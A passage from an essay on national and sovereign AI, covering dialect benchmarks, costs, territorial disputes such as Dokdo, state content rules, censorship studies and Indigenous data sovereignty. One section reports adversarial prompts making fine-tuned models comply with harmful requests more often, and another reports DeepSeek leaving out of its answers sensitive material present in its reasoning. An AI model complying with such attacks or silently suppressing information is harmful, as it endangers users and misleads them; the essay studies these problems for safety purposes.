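SraVaani's advantage seems to come from the recordings, which nobody else had used in this way. Google supported the work, so even this success was not purely national. A foreign company with the same recordings might do as well, but no large company had prioritized these languages.

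Small specialised models can also have an advantage with written dialects. In *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), models fine-tuned to recognise 11 Indian dialects scored about 90 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 and GPT-4o scored 4. The comparison was unfair to the American models because the prompt asked them to name the dialect without listing the options, so a reasonable answer could be marked wrong for using a different name. The task also only involved identifying dialects, which is much easier than advising someone in them.

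More training on a dialect does not always help. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) studied Québec French and concluded that developers should not treat continued pretraining as the default response when a model has had too little training on a dialect.

### Law and cost per query

There is little evidence that national models handle their own country's law better than foreign ones, even though it seems a natural subject for them. On a Korean legal test, the Korean model Solar Open 2 scored 75.5 and the American model GPT-5.4 mini scored 75.3, effectively a tie. The results of Thomson Reuters' adapted Chinese model suggest that good legal documents may matter more than a model's origin.

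Cost per query is a better argument for national models. On Upstage's own test of Korean office work, its Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 86.9, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, Solar Open 2 needs about 250 gigabytes of memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 1,600, so holding the weights takes two 180-gigabyte chips for the Korean model and nine for the Chinese one. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 85.0 and is nearly as cheap to hold in memory as Solar Open 2, so a buyer does not need a national model to save money.

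A cheaper model can cost more once someone has to correct its mistakes. Suppose a national model charges 0.1 cents per answer and gets 80% right, while a frontier model charges 1 cent and gets 90% right. For 1,000 questions, the national model saves $9 but makes 100 more mistakes, so it is cheaper overall only if correcting a mistake costs less than 9 cents. That might be true for sorting emails by topic, but not for advice on a tax return.

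### What adaptation does to safeguards

A model's safeguards can weaken when developers train it further. Chae and colleagues tested models with adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama complied two to three times as often as the base model they share, and Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either.

This result is more informative than most of the exam scores because the models share a base and a size. But it comes from one automated attack method, and other methods might rank the models differently. The risk also extends beyond national models. Earlier research found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when developers do not intend it, so an American bank that adapted Llama for mortgage advice would run the same risk. National projects may be more likely to overlook the problem if they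 judge success mainly by language and culture.

An unmodified foreign model may also be unsafe in the local language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports emerging evidence that safety training can work less well outside English, especially in languages with little training text. A likely reason, given by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, is that developers train and test their models mainly in English.

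Government institutes have begun to test models together in multiple languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards.

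According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the exercise's testing methods also had problems: translations were imperfect, grading involved subjective judgement, and automatic scoring had limits. A government that simply translates an English safety test and has another model mark the answers could therefore miss serious failures.

Developers can train safeguards alongside other skills. Upstage made twelve specialist versions of Solar Open 2, including one for safety and one for recognising when not to answer. The final model then wrote its own answers to prompts and, for each prompt, learned to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for every next token. Upstage aimed to combine the twelve skills without letting one erase another.

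Solar Open 2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on safety in the blind comparison, which is encouraging, but that result does not show how well Solar Open 2 resists deliberate attacks. Most national projects also could not train twelve versions of a large model. A smaller team that adapts a foreign model could include refusals in the local language in its fine-tuning data and run the same safety tests before and after adaptation. Running the tests twice costs little and would have revealed the change in Typhoon and Nordic-Llama.

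### Is accuracy the wrong test?

Defenders of national models can reply that accuracy against a frontier model is the wrong test when the aim is control, skills or continuity of service. A hospital does not reject a backup generator because grid electricity is cheaper. This is a good reply, but it means that a national model should be compared with other ways of achieving those aims.

For a government that wants a model no foreign supplier can switch off, the main alternative to a national model is the best foreign open-weight model, run on the government's own servers. Many national models perform worse than that alternative too. K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, but Google's open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion, solved more than twice as many K-BrowseComp problems. Solar Open 2 compares better, roughly matching an open-weight rival of its size. A ministry could then reasonably prefer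 the Korean model because its developers are nearby and can explain how they trained it. A ministry that distrusts Chinese models might accept a somewhat lower score for the same reason.

Skills are harder to measure, but a team's rate of improvement is better evidence of them than its current rank. The first Solar Open scored 15.4% on a test of repairing real software, and its successor scored 70.4% about half a year later. The successor is more than twice as large, which explains part of the gain, but training a larger model successfully is one of the skills the Korean government wants.

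These benefits go mainly to the state and its engineers, while users get worse answers. A patient who asks about a medicine isn't helped by the country having gained experienced developers. A government can avoid much of this conflict by paying for a national model to build skills or keep a backup ready, while letting each public service use whichever model does best in that service's own tests.

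## Who decides which national values and facts a model should express?

The companies that train the models make most of these decisions, although Chinese law restricts what a chatbot may write and other governments have begun to set terms for the models they buy. Accuracy tests can't determine which answer a model should give when two governments officially disagree. The best-known case in the debate about sovereign AI is the dispute over the rocky islets between Korea and Japan, called Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese. South Korea has controlled them since the 1950s and keeps police there, but Japan also claims them.

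### Three answers about Dokdo

In January 2024 Seo Kyungduk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University in Seoul, publicised ChatGPT's answer when asked which country Dokdo belongs to. ChatGPT called the islets internationally disputed territory, including in English and Japanese, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"... Seokyeongdeok says "Nonsense answer"*. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini gave similar answers, according to *The Sovereign AI Debate and Prospects of “Korean” AI* from KEI, a Washington institute that works on behalf of a South Korean public body.

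South Korea and Japan disagree even about whether the islets of Dokdo, or Takeshima in Japanese, are "disputed", so the word is not neutral. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Korean Government's Basic Position on Dokdo* that "no territorial dispute exists". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the islets inherently Japanese in *Japan's Consistent Position on the Territorial Sovereignty over Takeshima*, but it also seeks to settle "the dispute" under international law.

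| Answer | Content | Who would object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | South Korea controls the islets, Japan also claims them, and their ownership is disputed | Mainly Seoul, which denies that there is a dispute |
| Korean | The islets are Korean by history, geography and international law, so there is nothing to negotiate | Tokyo |
| Japanese | The islets are Japanese, South Korea occupies them illegally, and the two countries should settle the matter under international law | Seoul |

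The roles are reversed in the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. There, Japan denies that a dispute exists. A rule that models must call every contested territory "disputed" would therefore tend to favour the government that doesn't hold the land.

Yew and colleagues write that GPT-4's answer on Dokdo "sparked" South Korea's efforts to build its own models. This overstates its role, since Naver had released HyperCLOVA X in August 2023, five months before Seo's complaint. The controversy more likely added a patriotic argument for existing projects. KEI reports that some critics in Seoul compared the appeals to use HyperCLOVA X with the campaign to buy Korean goods after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

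The complaints continued in April 2026, when Google Translate caused an outcry by translating "Dokdo" as "Takeshima", according to the OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026).

A Korean company can make the same mistake. In October 2025, Naver's AI search listed Dokdo in its answer to a query about "Japanese territory". *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?* (Shin, 2025) reports that the source was the Japanese foreign ministry's website. Naver corrected the answer after Seo complained, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*. Training on Korean text might not have prevented the error, because the search had found a Japanese document and repeated it. But as a Korean company, Naver had strong reasons to fix it quickly. The South Korean government may soon have to handle such complaints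 itself, because it is about to launch services built on domestic models, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

### How origin, language and wording change the answer

Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models about four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. They presented each dispute in four ways: as an open question, a question to a historian, a true-or-false statement, and a choice between two countries. Human raters then recorded which country each answer supported, if any.

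The Korean model, Bllossom, took Korea's side in 29 of its 36 answers to the last three kinds of question about disputes involving Korea. It did so in only 2 of its 12 answers to the open questions, and the other ten were neutral or unusable. Those two answers were both about Dokdo, in reply to questions in Chinese and English. A user who asked Bllossom for its thoughts on the other two disputes would not have seen it take a side, but a student using it to check a true-or-false exercise about them probably would have.

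Bllossom is an adapted version of Llama 3, and Llama tended to favour Japan, so the adaptation probably changed its leaning. But a model's country of origin did not predict every result. The Japanese model was split between the two countries, and China's Qwen supported Korea in 9 of 16 answers about Dokdo. Kim and Kim used only sixteen basic questions and mostly small, older models, so their results are a poor guide to current chatbots. *Which country should own Takeshima (Dokdo)?*, a recent poll by the software vendor Opper, is even weaker evidence, but it also found that models take sides when they have to choose. Three of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, picked Korea.

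The language of the question can also change a model's answer. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. When the researchers told it to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it chose Ukraine in both languages. The answers became consistent because the researchers had chosen a standard, international recognition, which Russia rejects. That standard would help less with Dokdo, because no UN body has decided who owns the islets.

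The documents given to a model can also change its answer. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested GPT-4o on who owns the Spratly Islands, which six countries claim. Without documents, the model answered Vietnam in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and China in Chinese. When the researchers supplied English documents, its answers in Chinese changed to Vietnam, though most of the documents were neutral. A government that wants one official answer would therefore have to control the model's search results as well as its training.

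### China's rules

China comes closest to having the state decide which values a model should express. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. These twelve official values include patriotism and harmony, as well as democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), shows that the same article bans incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, content that harms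 the country's image or undermines national unity, and more widely prohibited material such as obscenity and incitement to terrorism.

A company must assess the safety of any service that could shape public opinion and file the service with the authorities before releasing it. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* counts 48 services that completed this process in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April.

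A national standard, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, supports this filing and testing. An earlier technical document, from February 2024, shows how such tests work. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and must get acceptable answers to 90%. It also needs two lists of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first list and no more than 5% of those sampled from the second.

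The second list covers China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects. If testers sample 300 of its questions, the model may refuse at most 15. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model refuse to discuss politics, and the model has to give answers about Chinese history that the authorities will accept. The document also bars developers from training on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful by the same list of risks.

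China has since added to these rules. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes a general commitment to stronger AI ethics and safety oversight, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Rules for chatbots that imitate people followed on 15 July. Article 8 of those rules bans certain content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures*. The draft version would also have required training data to be in line with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture", according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

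### The American order and Korean textbooks

The United States uses its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

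The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its definition of neutrality favors one side of an American political dispute. The order doesn't apply to chatbots sold to the public, but a company that doesn't want to maintain separate versions might change its model for everyone.

South Korea's education ministry approves school textbooks under guidelines that prohibit denying the country's territory. In 2024, some approved AI textbooks nevertheless called Dokdo a "territorial dispute area", according to *AI Textbooks Captured by Internet Garbage Information*, an opinion column in The Asia Business Daily. The column faulted the ministry for failing to enforce its guidelines.

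| | China | United States | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products covered | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Language models that federal agencies buy | Textbooks that need state approval |
| Main content rule | Core socialist values and a list of bans | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Constitutional values and national territory |
| Check | Testing and filing before release | Contract terms and documents from the supplier | Official review |
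| Possible consequence | The company may not offer the service | The agency may end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model | Schools cannot use it as an approved textbook |

Official positions can also enter AI systems without a government order. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a dataset of cultural questions and answers. The instructions for its AI grader include a rule on terms sensitive to South Korea's foreign ministry. An answer that mentions Takeshima must also use the name Dokdo, and one that mentions the Sea of Japan must add "East Sea", the name Seoul prefers. Requiring both names is milder than the government's position, but people who later use the dataset may not know that the rule was applied.

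### Evidence of creators' and states' influence

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked popular models to describe about 4,000 political figures. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. This avoids asking models directly for their opinions, a method that earlier tests had shown to be unreliable. An early version compared English with Chinese, and a later one used all six official languages of the United Nations.

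One study found that models from different regions rated the same people differently, and so did the same model when used in different languages. Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong publisher and critic of Beijing, was rated more favorably in English than in Chinese, while Deng Xiaoping was rated more favorably in Chinese. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, so there is no single "American" view for a national model to correct. The study shows that answers vary with a model's creator, but its results can't show how much of this variation is deliberate and how much comes from the training text.

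*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared how Chinese and American models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they tended to write less and make more errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The model may have been trained on too little text about Liu, which could itself be a result of censorship.

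The differences between Chinese and American models were larger than those between Chinese and English answers from the same model, so language alone does not explain the refusals. Counting refusals also misses some of the censorship. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answers to 646 sensitive prompts. Material about government accountability or public protest often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not know that anything had been left out.

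State media can influence models made abroad as well. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found large amounts of Chinese state-media text in open training datasets, and found that commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from it. When they further trained an open-weight model on Chinese propaganda, it answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English.

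Deciding which national values and facts a model should express is a particular problem for Taiwan, which shares a written language with China, a much larger country that claims its territory. KEI describes TAIDE, Taiwan's own model, partly as an attempt to distance Taiwan from Baidu's Ernie Bot. But Chinese web text contains mainland propaganda wherever a model is built, so the developers have to find it and decide what to exclude, which is also a political choice.

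### The case for national choice

National governments already decide what children learn about history, and voters can remove a government whose curriculum they dislike. If a ministry pays for an AI tutor, it can claim the same democratic mandate to choose what the tutor teaches. The right of peoples to self-determination also supports that claim.

If governments leave the choice to the market, foreign developers will keep making it. In July 2026, ChatGPT's app had 23.67 million users in South Korea and Gemini's had 9.47 million, according to figures quoted in the Korean news report *광복절 대표 얼굴은?* (최, 2026). The reporter asked both chatbots which independence activist should appear on a poster for Liberation Day, which marks the end of Japanese rule. ChatGPT chose Yu Gwan-sun, a teenage protester who died in prison, and emphasized her sacrifice. Gemini chose Kim Gu, who led the government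 in exile, and emphasized independence. Both answers are reasonable, but millions of Koreans get such answers from California companies they did not elect.

Foreign models adapt somewhat to their users. Seoul Shinmun's *영어 질문엔 논리, 한국어엔 공감”… AI 답변성향도 언어 따라 달랐다* (2026) reports that Anthropic analyzed about 300,000 conversations with Claude and found more empathy in its Korean answers and more concern with facts and logic in its English and Russian ones. Koreans may well like the difference, but they had no formal say in it.

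### The case against

A government that can correct a foreign company's account of the nation can also use that power to shield itself from criticism. KEI points out that Vladimir Putin justified building Russia's own AI by claiming that Western models are biased against Moscow, and that China has built a chatbot to spread Xi Jinping's ideas. Citizens who complain about foreign bias may end up with a model that refuses to discuss their own government's failures.

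Official history also changes. The newspaper column about Korea's AI textbooks complained that some of them called the Jeju April 3 incident a "communist riot". The incident was an uprising that began on the island of Jeju in 1948 and its bloody suppression. South Korea's military governments taught an account close to the textbooks' description. In 2003 an official inquiry attributed most of the deaths to government forces, and President Roh Moo-hyun apologised. If the state had controlled chatbots' answers in 1980, the chatbots would have repeated the false account and made it harder for the victims' families to challenge it.

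As this case shows, "national values" can mean the values of whoever governs. A majority may sincerely support an account of a minority's past that the minority knows to be wrong. A model that gives everyone the majority's view can do more damage than a textbook, because people also ask it for private advice.

International law also limits what governments can do. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". Users hold this right, so it applies even if a chatbot has no right to speak. Restrictions must be lawful and necessary for a recognised purpose, such as national security or public health. In 2011 the UN committee that interprets the covenant concluded that states may not punish people for opinions about historical facts. South Korea has ratified the covenant, but China has only signed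 it. The UNESCO Convention on cultural diversity also does not allow governments to violate freedom of expression.

These rules make it important to distinguish a government's own services from other services. The South Korean government has a reasonable case for deciding what a state school's AI tutor teaches about Dokdo, as it does with textbooks. Banning every chatbot that calls the islets disputed would be much harder to justify, because adults would lose access to an answer they may want to examine.

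### Which arguments need a democracy?

The argument from a democratic mandate fails where people cannot remove the government. The argument from self-determination still applies, because that right belongs to the people, but an unelected government has a weak claim to exercise it for them. The complaint about foreign developers is valid everywhere, but it shows only that they lack authority, not that the local government has it. A Chinese citizen, for example, may reasonably object to both OpenAI's choices and those of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

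Elections do not remove the objections either. A minority can lose every vote, and freedom of expression exists partly to protect people whom the majority would silence. In February 2024 an Indian minister suggested that Gemini had broken the law with its answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Soon afterwards his ministry told companies to get permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after criticism. India's press and industry could object publicly, which is much more dangerous in China. The case for national choice therefore depends on courts, a free press and an opposition as well as elections.

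### Several views, user choice and public input

A chatbot can often set out the main positions instead of choosing one, though someone still has to decide which positions to include. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’* (2026) describes a Washington Post test of five chatbots on 20 sensitive political questions. Only Gemini mostly presented both sides, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok often gave progressive answers.

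A good answer about Dokdo could separate the facts from the claims. South Korea controls the islets and denies that there is a dispute, while Japan claims them and wants the dispute settled under international law. South Korea could hardly deny that Japan claims the islets, since it summoned a Japanese diplomat over that claim in April 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Again Claims "Dokdo Is Japanese Territory" in Diplomatic Bluebook* (2026).

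This approach works badly when one side denies well-established events. Another dispute that Kim and Kim discuss concerns the "comfort women", whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. Governments still disagree about legal responsibility and compensation, and a chatbot should explain both positions. But it should not present the system's existence as a matter of opinion, since the Japanese government acknowledged the military's involvement in 1993.

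Users could also choose for themselves. A chatbot might offer the Korean curriculum's account, the Japanese one or a comparison, and label each clearly. The American order leaves room for this, because it allows judgements that the user requests. The main weakness is that most people never change a default setting, so whoever sets the default keeps most of the influence. Some users would also choose only the account they already believe.

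Public input can give the default more legitimacy. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic trained a model on the principles that had broad support. These overlapped by about half with the company's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about equally well in language and maths.

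A ministry could run a similar exercise for a national model, or hold a citizens' assembly in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and deliberate over several weekends. The ministry should include enough people from minorities and publish the points on which participants disagreed. Anthropic's exercise left out statements that divided the participants, which made the principles easier to agree on but removed some of the hardest questions.

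A national assembly is less useful for a dispute between countries. Koreans would probably agree about Dokdo, and a Japanese assembly could easily reach the opposite conclusion by an equally fair process. Jointly written answers would suit such disputes better. In 2005 historians, teachers and activists from China, Japan and South Korea published a shared history of the region while their governments were arguing about textbooks. A similar group could write answers about disputed territories and state where its members could not agree. Developers in Seoul and Tokyo could adopt these answers voluntarily, but a public chatbot in China could use only those that complied with Article 4.

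## Can Indigenous peoples and language communities hold sovereignty over AI?

Indigenous peoples can control their own recordings and the tools they build from them, and some already do. They have much less power over companies that already hold data in their languages. Unlike national claims to sovereignty, theirs are often directed at the state. New Zealand's government, for example, suppressed the Māori language for decades before it began to support it, so Māori have reason to be wary of letting that government decide how a chatbot uses their language.

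### A people's claim against a state

The UN rarely calls Indigenous peoples sovereign in its documents. Brown (2007) explains in *Sovereignty's Betrayals* that the UN Charter upholds the sovereignty of states, so the organisation uses "self-determination" instead. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, gives these peoples the right to control and develop their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures. But the declaration is not a binding treaty, and it rules out any reading that would authorise breaking up an existing state.

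Native American legal scholars use "cultural sovereignty" to mean a sovereignty that comes from a tribe's own traditions and community, and that no state can grant. In a 2001 article in the *Stanford Law & Policy Review*, the Comanche leader Wallace Coffey and the law professor Rebecca Tsosie argued that tribes should not rely only on the political sovereignty that American law recognises, because Congress and the federal courts can narrow it. Tsosie (2001), in *Land, Culture and Community*, applies cultural sovereignty to the ethics that guide how tribes treat their traditional lands. ASU Now's *Tsosie published in ‘Tulsa Law Review’* summarises a later article in which she applies it to museums that return ancestral remains. A tribe that wants a company to delete its recordings will probably still need a court, even though no court can abolish its cultural sovereignty.

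A state's claim to sovereignty can conflict with a people's claim. If a government gives the developers of a national model its whole sound archive, including interviews with Indigenous elders, the country becomes less dependent on foreign suppliers, but the elders' descendants lose their say over the recordings. A common definition of data sovereignty does not help the descendants. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), an article by the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, quotes a version in which data must follow the laws and customs of the nation-state where they are located. This would protect a Māori recording kept in New Zealand from foreign control, but not from control by the New Zealand government.

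### OCAP, CARE and Māori data governance

First Nations in Canada, who are one of the country's three Indigenous groups, set out the best-known alternative in 1998. A committee running a health survey agreed on three principles, ownership, control and access, and soon added possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines them as follows:

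- *Ownership*: a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
- *Control*: First Nations may seek control over every stage of research that affects them, from planning to managing the results.
- *Access*: they must be able to get information about themselves wherever someone else holds it, and to decide who else may see it.
- *Possession*: they physically hold the data, which lets them assert and protect their ownership.

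Possession matters most for AI, because a community may own the tapes of its elders and still lose control in practice if a company has trained a model on a copy.

The committee was responding to a long history of research that outsiders designed and kept. The Centre cites, for example, a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. It also explains that Western law has no concept of a community's rights in its information. Some First Nations have since passed their own privacy laws and set up committees to review research. The Centre insists that OCAP belongs to First Nations and is not a general Indigenous standard. It registered the name as a trademark after researchers misrepresented the principles.

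The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. They respond to the open-science movement's FAIR principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that FAIR encourages sharing but ignores differences in power. Carroll and the other researchers who developed CARE were concerned that communities had few chances to benefit from later uses of data, including machine learning.

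In *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga uses "Māori data sovereignty" for Māori rights and interests in data. It uses "Māori data governance" for the structures, legal instruments and policies through which Māori exercise control. The network wants Māori data stored in New Zealand whenever possible and wants Māori to decide which data are open. Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) extends these principles to algorithms.

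These principles apply very widely. *The principles of Māori data sovereignty*, a New Zealand government page from the Tertiary Education Commission, reproduces a definition of Māori data that includes any digitisable information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. This would cover a foreign linguist's grammar of Māori. The principles also allow collective rights to prevail over individual ones in some contexts, so a Māori actor who wanted to sell voice recordings to an American company might face objections from their own tribe. A rule against the sale would restrain both the company, which Kymlicka would accept, and the actor, which he would be suspicious of.

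New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law. Its founding document, the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, upholds Māori authority over *taonga*, or treasures. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) reports that Māori increasingly regard data as taonga. Tribes have gained more from access to data than from legal ownership of it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Te Whata platform gave them vaccination rates for small areas, mostly from government records, so they knew where to send their vaccination teams.

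### How Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five tribes. It spent decades interviewing elders who had grown up speaking Māori. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, but transcribing the recordings by hand was very slow, so it decided to train a computer to do it.

The computer needed recordings with matching text. In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which people used an app to record themselves reading Māori aloud, and The Spinoff reports that it received hundreds of hours of recordings within ten days. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Cambridge, the total was more than 300 hours, and the resulting model had a word error rate of 14%.

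*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, by Leoni, Steven and colleagues at Te Hiku (2024), reports that the training data then grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% on the team's own test set. The starting figure is worse than the 14% in the Cambridge abstract, presumably because the tests differed. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, which would mean an error in roughly one of every six words of mixed speech.

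Te Hiku did not always release the model with the best score. One version sometimes stopped transcribing when a second person began to speak. The team fixed this and the error rate fell, but language specialists noticed a new fault. Many speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions spelled such words correctly, but the new version sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, a meaningless phrase.

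The team suspected that the 930 hours of English it had added caused the problem, because English nearly always writes an "h" sound as "h". It held the model back until it had added about 90 hours of Māori with regional accents and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The model then handled the dialect correctly again, and its error rate improved. The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence, but the specialists would have released it anyway because either word was grammatical.

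This is good evidence that control can improve quality, although it is one incident that the team itself reported. A company that judged models by average error would probably have released the faulty version, and northern speakers would have found it worse than the old one.

Te Hiku's independence has the usual limits. It trains its own models in Kaitaia on a computer it bought at half price, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), but it relies on Nvidia's chips and software. The tribes it answers to are also scattered, with 84% of their members living outside the far north.

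### The guardianship licence and the objection to Whisper

Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, requires users to manage data under Māori custom and to return any benefit to the people the data came from. Te Hiku decided against open-source release because most Indigenous people lack the money and computers to profit from it, while large companies have both.

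A separate licence, Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers the online service through which other developers can use Te Hiku's speech tools. Under this licence, the person or group that submits a recording keeps guardianship of it. Kukutai reports that the licence bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech, and that developers must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access.

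In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, object to this on behalf of Te Hiku. They were at first excited about adapting Whisper to transcribe both Māori and English, but then they asked where the Māori speech had come from and inferred that OpenAI had scraped it without the right to do so.

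The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes their argument at length. They say that companies gain more from such models than minority communities do, and that governments could adapt an open model like Whisper to spy on Indigenous groups. They also argue that the communities that supplied the speech should decide what others may do with it. Only Māori, in their view, should sell Māori language services, because outsiders once tried to wipe the language out.

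I find the complaint about consent the strongest, since someone who spoke on tribal radio in 1995 could not have agreed to have their speech used to train a commercial model. The claim to an exclusive right to sell is harder to defend. Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, replies that Māori have commercialised the language too, for example through an online dictionary that charges users, and that nobody complains until a Māori-owned business is under threat.

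Te Hiku has refused companies that wanted its data, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. OpenAI never asked, so Te Hiku had no chance to refuse. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without Māori and release it again. Even if OpenAI did so, anyone who had downloaded the original weights could keep using them.

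At a workshop in November 2026, the technologist Amber Craig compared the behaviour of AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed land that other peoples already lived on (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

### Open and reserved licences in Africa

African researchers have more often chosen to share their work. Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a volunteer network that began in 2019. Its members include engineers as well as translators and speakers without formal training in computing. Its first large project produced translation tests for more than 30 African languages, and contributors became co-authors of the paper. Africans control Masakhane's work by choosing the problems and doing the research, without needing to keep outsiders from using the results.

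One complaint about freely shared datasets is that a rich company can earn more from them than the people who made them. A team led by the legal scholar Chijioke Okorie at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence to address this. Users in Africa and other developing countries can use the data on open terms, while those in rich countries have to agree to give something back, such as money or training. A start-up in Kampala could use a set of Luganda recordings without paying, but Google would have to negotiate. One difficulty is deciding which terms should apply if Google later buys the start-up.

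### What does Pearl-Chat's low loss show?

Pearl-Chat, released in October 2026, is a fully open language model for Luganda, which has more than 10 million speakers, mostly in Uganda. Kambale and Sankara (*Pearl-Chat*, 2026) trained it from scratch in less than four minutes on about 3.3 million tokens of text, half of them from the Bible. It has about 8.5 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the smaller Apertus model.

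Its tokeniser is promising, though Kambale and Sankara compared it with GPT-4o's on only one sentence. It split the ten-word Luganda sentence into 16 tokens, while GPT-4o's split it into 32.

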